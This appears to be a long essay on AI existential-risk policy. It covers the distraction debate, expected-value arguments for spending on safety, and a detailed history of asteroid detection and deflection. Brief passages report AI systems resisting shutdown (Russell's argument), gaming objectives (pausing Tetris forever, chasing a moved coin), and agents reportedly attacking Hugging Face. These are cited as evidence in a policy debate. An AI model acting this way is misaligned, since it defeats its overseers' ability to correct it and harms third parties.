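| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only one of these results, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group of that study also rated AI as both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

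*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

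The evidence on institutions is thinner but mostly points the same way. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but grant that some trade-offs are real. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a pause, so they aren't all disinterested. Their examples also don't show how much time people spent on the vetoed bill. Constantin points out in her report on Ng that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act names both the misuse and security risks he takes seriously and the loss of control he dismisses.

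Richards and colleagues claim that giving priority to extinction risk may hurt work on present harms, but not the other way round. This is hard to reconcile with their premise that attention is finite, since an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on extinction risk. They could answer that work on present harms reduces extinction risk too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports this answer by describing ways the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. But where the two kinds of work overlap, each should benefit the other. For example, a test for whether a system manipulates people is useful for addressing both fraud and takeover.

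The distraction argument is most convincing when applied to particular policies. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands but would also make the industry less transparent and easier to monopolise. A government's choice about such limits should depend on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is.

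### AI as protection from other dangers

In a November 2023 column republished by Advisor Perspectives, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that AI is no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war. He thinks AI is more likely to lower total risk than raise it, because humanity needs better science to deal with the other threats. Ng told the Senate that AI is a critical part of our response to climate change and pandemics, and that anyone studying how it raises some risks must also model how it lowers others. If they are right, slowing AI down could lead to more deaths.

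Cowen adds that markets show no sign that investors expect doom, and that the pessimists he asks have rarely adjusted their investments. They may have good reason not to, since savings are still useful if the world survives.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) considers how delaying superintelligence by a year would change net existential risk. The delay would give researchers another year to make superintelligence safe, but it would also leave humanity without its protection from other risks for another year. Delay therefore lowers net risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from everything else.

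He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the problem would take about 50 years to solve. If progress is steady, each year of work removes about one percentage point of that risk. For natural risks he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 a century, of which asteroids contribute only 1 in a million. A year's delay therefore adds about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, 10,000 times less than the AI risk it removes. Including nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage raises the added risk to about 0.003 points a year, which is still about 300 times less.

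McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but even if his estimate of the risk from AI were 1,000 times too high, the benefit of delaying AI would still outweigh the natural risks of waiting. Asteroids are therefore a very weak reason to hurry AI development unless the risk from AI is tiny.

Ng thinks it is. If the risk starts at his one in 10 million and also falls to zero over 50 years, a year's delay reduces it by one in 500 million. Ord's figure for the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact in that year is one in 100 million, five times as large. On these numbers, protection from asteroids would be reason enough to build AI sooner, provided that AI could stop them. So the argument that AI will protect us depends on AI being safe, and can't be used to support that claim.

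Other human-made dangers are a better reason to hurry. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. McAleese combines these to get about 8%. Spread evenly over a century, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, well below the one point that delay removes. But these risks may arrive suddenly, when somebody invents the technology. If a short delay meant that a new way of making plagues came before the AI that could have defended against it, the delay might add several percentage points of risk at once. McAleese concludes that delay could raise or lower the total risk, depending on how large these other risks are and whether they are growing.

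The calculation also assumes that researchers use the extra time well and that a safe superintelligence would remove the other risks. A year of delay would gain very little if nobody worked on safety during it. And AI might make engineered pandemics more likely before it makes them less likely, so hurrying could bring forward one of the dangers it was meant to prevent.

Some of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Ng's example for climate change is ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps scientists understand weather and climate. A government could encourage tools like that and still slow down the systems that people fear. McAleese recommends this kind of selective policy, called differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. It requires governments to know which systems are which, and they are unlikely to find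 out if they treat AI risk as unworthy of attention.

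## The case for giving priority to an unlikely catastrophe

Ng and LeCun think an AI catastrophe is too remote to be a priority. A common reply is that a catastrophe does not have to be likely to deserve priority. People insure houses that will probably never burn down, and governments might likewise spend money on a disaster that will probably never come. Some people who make this argument use an asteroid as their example, and economists have tried to estimate how much spending the argument would justify.

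### Starting work early

In a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, Russell imagines astronomers spotting an asteroid decades before it is due to hit Earth in 2069. He says nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody could know in advance how long one would take. A solution that takes 20 years to build would be ready in time with 50 years' warning but not with 15. With AI, nobody knows how long the danger will take to arrive or how long it will take to find a solution.

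Russell's example is a good answer to Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, but it assumes that astronomers have seen the asteroid and calculated its path. A sceptic can agree that people should start preparing early in that case but deny that anyone has identified a comparable threat from AI.

As evidence that something is coming, Russell points to the enormous sums companies are spending to build it. He adds that a machine pursuing a fixed objective would try to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective once it was off. The spending is a fact, but the prediction about the machine comes from theory. A sceptic could reject the prediction, or doubt that the companies will succeed.

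AI systems have already pursued goals their makers did not intend, on a small scale. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, which had learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right of the stage, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. They say that such faults had done little harm because people could shut the systems down or correct them. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face, which is harder to call harmless. Like small meteorites, these cases don't show whether anything large enough to kill everyone is on its way.

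### If half of all astronomers were worried

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, argues from expert opinion. He imagines that half of astronomers give a large inbound asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and expects that humanity would rush to deflect it. He then cites a 2022 survey in which, he says, half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds. The film in his title is about scientists who cannot get anyone to carry out their workable plan to stop an asteroid. He sorts common dismissals of AI risk into kinds of "asteroid denial", such as "It won't hit us for a long time" and "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable".

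Shulman and Thornley give the median answer in that survey as 5% and warn that answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. The lower figure makes little difference to the argument, since people would surely try to deflect an asteroid with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The source of the percentages matters more. Astronomers calculate the odds of an impact from repeated measurements of an object's position, and further measurements usually settle whether it will hit. AI researchers are giving opinions about machines that nobody has built, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) gives the sceptical view in its subtitle, that being able to imagine a terrible event doesn't mean it will happen.

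A sceptic can fairly trust a 10% estimate from an AI researcher less than one from an astronomer, but that doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. If the researchers' figure is ten times too high, the risk is still 1%, and governments would not ignore an asteroid with a 1% chance of ending humanity.

### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He uses an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, to show that the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart patients who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone with a real heart problem could kill them. Criminal courts do the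 reverse and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

Price thinks that wrongly dismissing the risk of an AI catastrophe would be so harmful that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the catastrophe, though he doesn't claim that it is likely.

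He suggests using the accident rate of commercial flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he supposes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Ng's hypothetical estimate only just meets this standard, and would fail it if even one of Ng's three guesses were too low.

Price expects the objection that nobody can measure these probabilities, and replies that risk managers rarely have good statistics. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer one in 100. That gap shows how wrong confident people can be about a rare disaster. But Price concedes that the engineers who warned against the Challenger launch had designed the part that failed. AI specialists,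 by contrast, disagree with each other about a system that doesn't exist yet.

A sceptic's best reply is that a false alarm about AI could do much more harm than one in an emergency room. An emergency room can be cautious because a false alarm there only takes up a bed and some tests. Price's low bar seems right for AI too if taking the risk seriously means paying for research and inspections, since a false alarm would then do little harm. But if it means banning a technology that could cure diseases, many people might die because of a false alarm. His principle is therefore a strong reason to investigate the danger, but we can't use it to decide how much to give up to avoid it.

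The argument also needs a lower limit on probability. Otherwise anyone could justify any demand by describing a bad enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That may be true, but his argument then depends on the same disputed estimates as Tegmark's.

### What a lower risk is worth

Governments already put a price on small reductions in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it from surveys and from choices such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. They generally use $10 million or more.

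A policy that lowers a country's risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points cuts each person's chance of dying by one in 1,000. In a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, that saves 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, the policy is worth $3.4 trillion, and this calculation leaves out future generations and foreigners. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, the policy would make no difference to whether the catastrophe happened.

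The result depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the policy removes:

| Risk without the policy | Share of the risk removed | Reduction in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01 | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 | $34 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | All of it | 0.00001 | $340 million |

The last row uses Ng's estimate. If he is right, removing the whole risk would be worth only about $1 a person, and large programmes would be a waste. If the risk is 1%, a policy that removes only a small part of it can still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

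Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics together. They define a catastrophe as any event that kills at least five billion people, and propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would lower the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a population of 330 million, a low value of $7 million per life, and a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, that reduction is worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

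Their case for the 0.1 points is weak. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They may well be right, but this is only their judgement. Most of the money would go on pandemics, and up to $10 billion, about 3% of the total, on AI safety and governance, so a reader could accept the whole package and still think the AI part useless.

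On the other hand, a small reduction in risk is enough to justify spending $10 billion. In the example of 340 million people, the risk would need to fall by only about 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million.

### How much risk money can remove

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) arrives at much larger sums. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. In 10 million simulations with the risk somewhere between 0 and 2%,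 the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

These percentages look far too high. In the main case, Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. He seems to have compared a benefit measured in years of income with a cost measured in decades of income, which understates the cost about tenfold. If so, the first dollar spent in his main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and spending is worth its cost only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The figures are from a draft dated March 2025, but Jones still says in the abstract of the chapter he later published that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

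The correction shows how much depends on what the money achieves. On Jones's assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum. Both figures are guesses. The first few billion dollars probably do more good than Jones's average suggests, because few people work on the problem and the money can go to the most promising research first. That supports a budget in the billions much better than one in the trillions.

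### Counting the benefits of AI

A policy that slows AI down also deprives people of any benefits AI would have provided in the meantime. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* discusses this objection, which the legal scholar John McGinnis makes strongly.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes him as saying there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because AI's benefits are certain and there is no consensus that the risk exists. But a lack of consensus doesn't make the probability zero, so the calculation should still include the harm, multiplied by its probability, along with the benefits.

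At Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, a country of 340 million produces about $29 trillion a year. A policy that kept GDP 1% lower for ten years would cost $2.9 trillion, just under the $3.4 trillion that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth. If the policy kept GDP 2% lower, it would cost $5.8 trillion, more than that benefit. Safety research can easily be worth its cost, but a general slowdown has to remove much more risk to justify its own.

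Estimates of how much risk would be worth taking for the sake of AI differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if the risk were as high as 97%.

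The gap comes mainly from what they expect AI to provide. Growth makes people richer, but extra money matters less the richer they are. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1−x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

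That comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom also considers waiting, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. If, as McAleese guesses, a year's work lowers the risk from 50% to 49%, the chance of surviving AI rises from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%. People now alive would then do slightly better not to wait. McAleese's own comparison strongly favoured delay, but it left out ordinary deaths. Bostrom finds that a delay of a few years is often worthwhile when the risk is higher or research goes faster. He favours developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully.

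His reasoning implies that older people have the most to gain from launching AI sooner. Haggstrom is 58, but he calls the position abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. The reasoning is also no objection to safety work that causes no delay. A person who might live another 1,400 years has more to gain from a slightly safer launch than one who expects another 40.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

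Money for AI safety could instead be spent on reducing other dangers. Shulman and Thornley take their estimates for the next century from Toby Ord, who gives 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The estimate for AI is the largest, but they call it the most speculative, since nuclear weapons and engineered germs already exist.

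The evidence of risk is strongest for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost. People can support those measures without believing in an unprecedented disaster. A government that funded work on the best-supported risks first would start with pandemics, and it could still afford $10 billion for AI.

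Larger programmes would compete more with each other. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) shows that if society faces five catastrophes, each worth preventing on its own, it may be right to prevent only three. The cost of each project comes out of the same incomes, and preventing one disaster is worth less if another may strike anyway. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spend several percent of GDP on AI risk alone, but it hardly affects a programme that costs less than 0.01% of GDP.

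### Counting future generations

Some philosophers think these calculations leave out most of what is at stake, because extinction would also prevent the lives of the vast numbers of people who may otherwise live after us. In 2013 Bostrom imagined one billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Others have used the same reasoning to argue that early searches for dangerous asteroids saved lives for a few cents each.

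Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that creating more good lives is better, but disputes the arithmetic. Bostrom's figure treats extinction as a single danger, although the risk recurs every century. If the risk is r in each century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1−r)ᴺ. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many advocates of more work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A seemingly minute reduction in the total risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, including in centuries we can barely influence.

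Later dangers also lower the value of surviving this one, so the more pessimistic someone is about later centuries, the less they should sacrifice to get through this century. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries, and cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points would add half a year of human existence on average. At a constant 1% a century, the same cut would add ten years. If a billion years were guaranteed after this century, it would add a million years.

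Thorstad shows how much assumptions about existential risk affect cost estimates, using a study of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would lower biological risk by 1%. One of the study's estimates was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total existential risk of 20% a century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, and counting only the risk removed this century raises it to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

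His remaining objection is that calculations like Bostrom's usually assume the population stays high for as long as humanity lasts, whereas standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. Digital minds might push the number back up, if they are possible and their lives count, but relying on them adds another uncertain assumption.

The main defence of the long-term argument is the idea that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Ord defended this idea before Thorstad's paper appeared, and Thorstad accepts that it could keep the value of reducing risk high. If the risk fell to 0.001% a century after this one, humanity could expect to last about ten million years, and cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points would add about 10,000 years to that expectation. The economists Leopold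 Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that the risk might fall because richer societies can spend more on safety. Bostrom suggests that it might fall because a superintelligence with the right goals could help prevent wars and stop new biological weapons.

Either could happen, but the risk would have to stay low for thousands of centuries, and nobody can check whether it will. If there is no time of perils and the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to last five more centuries, about 12 times the 40 years that the average living person has left. Counting future generations is therefore still a good reason to spend more than the short-term calculation suggests, but a much weaker one than Bostrom's numbers would give.

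Thorstad's objections have little effect on the calculation for people already alive. It uses the risk over the next decade and today's population, so it doesn't depend on estimates about distant centuries. Background risk matters only within present lifetimes, and even at 20% a century it lowers the chance of living another 40 years by less than a tenth.

Shulman and Thornley also prefer this version for a political reason. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out of office. Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much extra to pay for the distant future. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build large refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start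 again.

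## How asteroid risk was measured and reduced

Astronomers have searched for dangerous asteroids for decades, the US Congress has set targets for the search, and NASA has practised knocking an asteroid off course. We know the risk is small largely because of this work. Most individuals ignore asteroids, and people who compare AI to asteroids usually assume that society as a whole does too and is right to.

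### Calculating the hazard

Researchers estimate how many people asteroids would kill in an average year by multiplying how often objects of each size hit the Earth by how many people such an impact would kill. They can estimate how often impacts happen from craters on the Moon, which record past impacts. They can also count near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's orbit, and calculate how often these should hit the Earth.

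Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million near-Earth objects over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives each object a yearly chance of about four in a billion. The team estimated that there are 22,800 real near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, so one should hit about every 11,000 years. Because this estimate rests on only three hits, one more or one fewer would have changed the impact rate by a third. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a more detailed model of the asteroid population, gives an interval of about 20,000 years.

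The damage from an impact depends mainly on the object's energy. At a given speed and density, energy rises with the cube of the width, so an object ten times as wide carries 1,000 times as much. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) measures this energy in megatons of TNT. The atmosphere protects us from impacts below about 10 megatons, the energy of a rocky object 50 metres wide. An impact of about 500,000 megatons, from an object roughly 1.6 kilometres wide, would throw up enough dust to cool the planet and ruin harvests worldwide. The paper assumes that such an impact would kill 1.5 billion people, but warns that the true threshold for a global disaster could be ten times higher or lower.

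In the table below, the intervals for the middle three sizes come from *NEOMOD 3*. The others come from Morrison and colleagues and from Chapman's *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (2004).

| Width | Average time between impacts | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | A few centuries to over 1,000 years | Destroys a city, if it explodes over one |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | Devastates a region |
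| 1 km | 640,000 years | Close to the size that ruins harvests worldwide |
| 5 km | 33 million years | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction, killing nearly everyone |

An object about 10 kilometres wide probably killed the dinosaurs. If an object that size hits every 100 million years and would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, it would cause an average of 82 deaths a year. One person's chance of dying this way would then be 1 in 100 million a year, the level Russell proposed as a limit for AI. Over an 80-year life, the chance is about 1 in 1.25 million.

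Smaller impacts kill fewer people but happen much more often. An impact that kills 1.5 billion people every 500,000 years causes an average of 3,000 deaths a year. For dinosaur-sized impacts, Morrison and colleagues calculated only 50 a year, because the world had fewer people when they made the estimate. Impacts like the one that flattened thousands of square kilometres of Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 added some tens of deaths a year. So most of the hazard in these early estimates came from impacts that would leave most of humanity alive. Such impacts would be existential risks only if the survivors never recovered.

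Counting both the large impacts and the tsunamis, Morrison and colleagues estimated a person's lifetime chance of dying in an impact at about 1 in 20,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Ball's newspaper article *Beware bolts from the blue* reported a similar estimate by two of them as meaning that each of us is as likely to die in an impact as in a plane crash. That is correct as an average over a very long time, but nearly all of the average comes from a disaster that no human society has ever seen. Planes crash every year, while Morrison and colleagues knew of nobody in recorded history who had died in an asteroid impact.

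Nugent and colleagues find that an object over 140 metres wide is more likely to hit the Earth during a person's lifetime than lightning is to strike that person. They put the chance of such an impact at about 1 in 155 over 71 years. But this is the chance of an impact anywhere on the planet, and many such impacts would kill only a small fraction of humanity or nobody, so it doesn't mean that asteroids are more dangerous to an individual than lightning.

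### Why finding an asteroid removes most of the risk

The average impact rate is the best guide to the risk from asteroids that nobody has found. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and measured its orbit, they can usually predict its path for the next century and replace the average with a probability of impact for that particular asteroid, which is nearly always close to zero.

Suppose undiscovered asteroids account for 1,000 expected deaths a year. If astronomers find 90% of them and determine that none of those will hit Earth, the remaining 10% account for about 100 expected deaths a year. In general, if astronomers find a share c of the asteroids and all of those are harmless, the remaining risk is (1−c) times the original.

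Finding that no asteroid is going to hit Earth lowers the risk in Bostrom's sense, which depends on what people know at the time, but it doesn't save anyone, because nobody was going to die. To save lives, a search has to find an asteroid that is going to hit, early enough for someone to deflect it or evacuate the area.

According to Chapman, the estimate of 3,000 deaths a year had fallen to about 1,090 by 2004, because researchers thought that there were fewer large asteroids and that it would take a bigger one to cause a global catastrophe. He expected it to fall to 155 once astronomers had found 90% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide. Both estimates were very uncertain, with ranges of 363 to 3,209 before the search and 36 to 813 after it.

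At the 2004 world population of 6.4 billion, 1,090 deaths a year gives each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 70,000, and 155 deaths a year gives about 1 in 500,000. Better science lowered the estimated risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 70,000, and searching for the asteroids lowered it to 1 in 500,000.

The figure of 82 deaths a year from 10-kilometre objects is likewise an average over geological time, and the present danger is lower. By 1993, Morrison and colleagues could rule out any Earth-crossing asteroid big enough to cause a disaster on that scale, but not a large comet. Comets account for only about 1% of the total risk, according to Chapman, but we might get only months of warning before one hit.

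### From the dinosaurs to Spaceguard

In the seventeenth century, the astronomer Edmond Halley is said to have speculated that an impact had formed the Caspian Sea. But few scientists took the present danger of impacts seriously until 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. The following year, NASA sponsored a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on what a collision would do to people. Astronomers then knew of only 18 near-Earth asteroids.

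In the late 1980s, astronomers with better telescopes began to spot asteroids passing about as close to Earth as the Moon. These near misses made headlines, and Congress told NASA to study the threat. Morrison led an international team that proposed a search called Spaceguard for objects at least a kilometre wide. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro explained that the search would need six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, and thought it well worth doing because it was so cheap.

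In 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, which showed that large impacts still happen. In 1998, NASA formally took on the search for near-Earth asteroids and promised to find 90% of those over a kilometre wide within ten years. By early 2004, astronomers had found about 55%. NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had found more than 90%, about three years late.

In 2005, Congress had already given NASA the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed it by a long way. According to Nugent and colleagues, astronomers had found 11,186 of these objects by January 2025, and estimates of the share found range from 38% to 55%. None of the objects found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, but about half of the objects this size have not been found.

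NASA nevertheless puts the chance of an impact endangering human existence this century at essentially zero, as Broad and Metz reported. A 140-metre asteroid could destroy a large area but could not end humanity, and astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids large enough to do so.

### Learning to deflect one

Finding a dangerous asteroid is of limited use if nobody can stop it. In September 2022, NASA's DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and its orbital period by 33 minutes.

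A push of that size, multiplied over a year, would move an asteroid only about 80 kilometres, and the Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide. That is why Nugent and colleagues say a similar mission could prevent an impact if it had years or decades of notice. DART also tested only one method on one small asteroid. Chapman thought moving an object two or three kilometres wide would be very challenging even with decades of warning.

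To give more warning, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, its first infrared space telescope designed to find dangerous asteroids and comets. It will search parts of the sky near the Sun that ground-based telescopes have trouble observing. In October 2026, NASA was still working on the spacecraft's sunshade, its largest component, which had arrived ahead of schedule in May (NASA 2026). The telescope will launch no earlier than September 2027, and NASA has committed to launching it by June 2028, with a development budget of $1.2 billion.

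For the 2023 fiscal year, NASA asked for only $39.9 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope, far less than it had previously planned, and said it would postpone the launch from 2026 to 2028. *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* reports that Congress then ordered NASA to spend at least $90 million, which was not enough to restore the original date. Governments do pay for planetary defence, the work of finding, tracking and if necessary deflecting near-Earth objects, but they haven't always treated it as urgent.

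### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024, a telescope network called ATLAS discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide, which astronomers named 2024 YR4. By 27 January 2025, they had put the chance that it would hit the Earth above 1%. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning about an asteroid, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1%, for an impact on 22 December 2032.

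EarthSky explains that the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Only Apophis, which reached level 4 in 2004, has scored higher. In February 2025, further observations showed that 2024 YR4 would miss Earth.

The chance rose before it fell because better measurements narrowed the range of places the asteroid could pass, and at first the Earth was still within that range. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first measurements allow an asteroid to pass anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If more measurements shorten the line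 again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. Many harmless asteroids would follow this pattern, and a rising probability doesn't mean astronomers made a mistake.

By June 2025, astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth, but asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, as Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*. A lunar impact would not have seriously endangered people on Earth, but it might have damaged satellites and threatened any astronauts on the Moon.

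Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid 2024 YR4 again. Two of them, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it in February 2026, when it would be extremely faint, and they obtained time on the telescope. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), they measured its position 14 times more precisely than astronomers had been able to predict it. The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres, plus or minus 800. Farnocchia (2026) states in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

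A miss was the likely outcome, since about 97 in every 100 asteroids correctly given a 3% chance of hitting will miss, so it does not make the warning a false alarm. An object this size might have destroyed a city but could not have threatened civilisation. Even so, governments had a warning system in place, and astronomers used one of the most powerful telescopes ever built to check whether the asteroid would hit the Moon.

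### What the work was worth

Economists and others have tried to work out how much to spend on reducing asteroid risk. In his book *Catastrophe*, the judge and economist Richard Posner valued a human life at $2 million, according to Insurance Journal (2017). The article also cites a British task force that in 2001 estimated a one in 250,000 chance each year of an impact that would kill at least 1.5 billion people. That is an average of 6,000 deaths a year, so at Posner's valuation, eliminating that risk would have been worth $12 billion a year.

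Matheny gave a larger figure in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction* (2020). He wrote that ordinary values for a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity had only one generation left. At $7 million a life, that corresponds to 2,300 to 4,600 expected deaths a year. The early estimate of 3,000 falls in that range, but Chapman's estimate of 155 would justify only about $1.1 billion a year.

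The astronomer Martin Rees arrived at a similar sum of $1 billion a year. Boslough (2019) explains that Rees assumed an impact every few million years that would kill a billion people and cost a decade of the world's economic output. All of these sums are the value of removing the entire risk, which no real programme would do.

Matheny also calculated that asteroid defence could save a year of life for about $2.50, on assumptions that the Lifeboat Foundation describes as rather pessimistic. The figure is low because he counted future generations. Suppose a $20 billion programme halves a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with ten billion people alive at any time, the programme saves eight billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, with about 40 years left each, the cost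 rises to around $120,000 per year of life.

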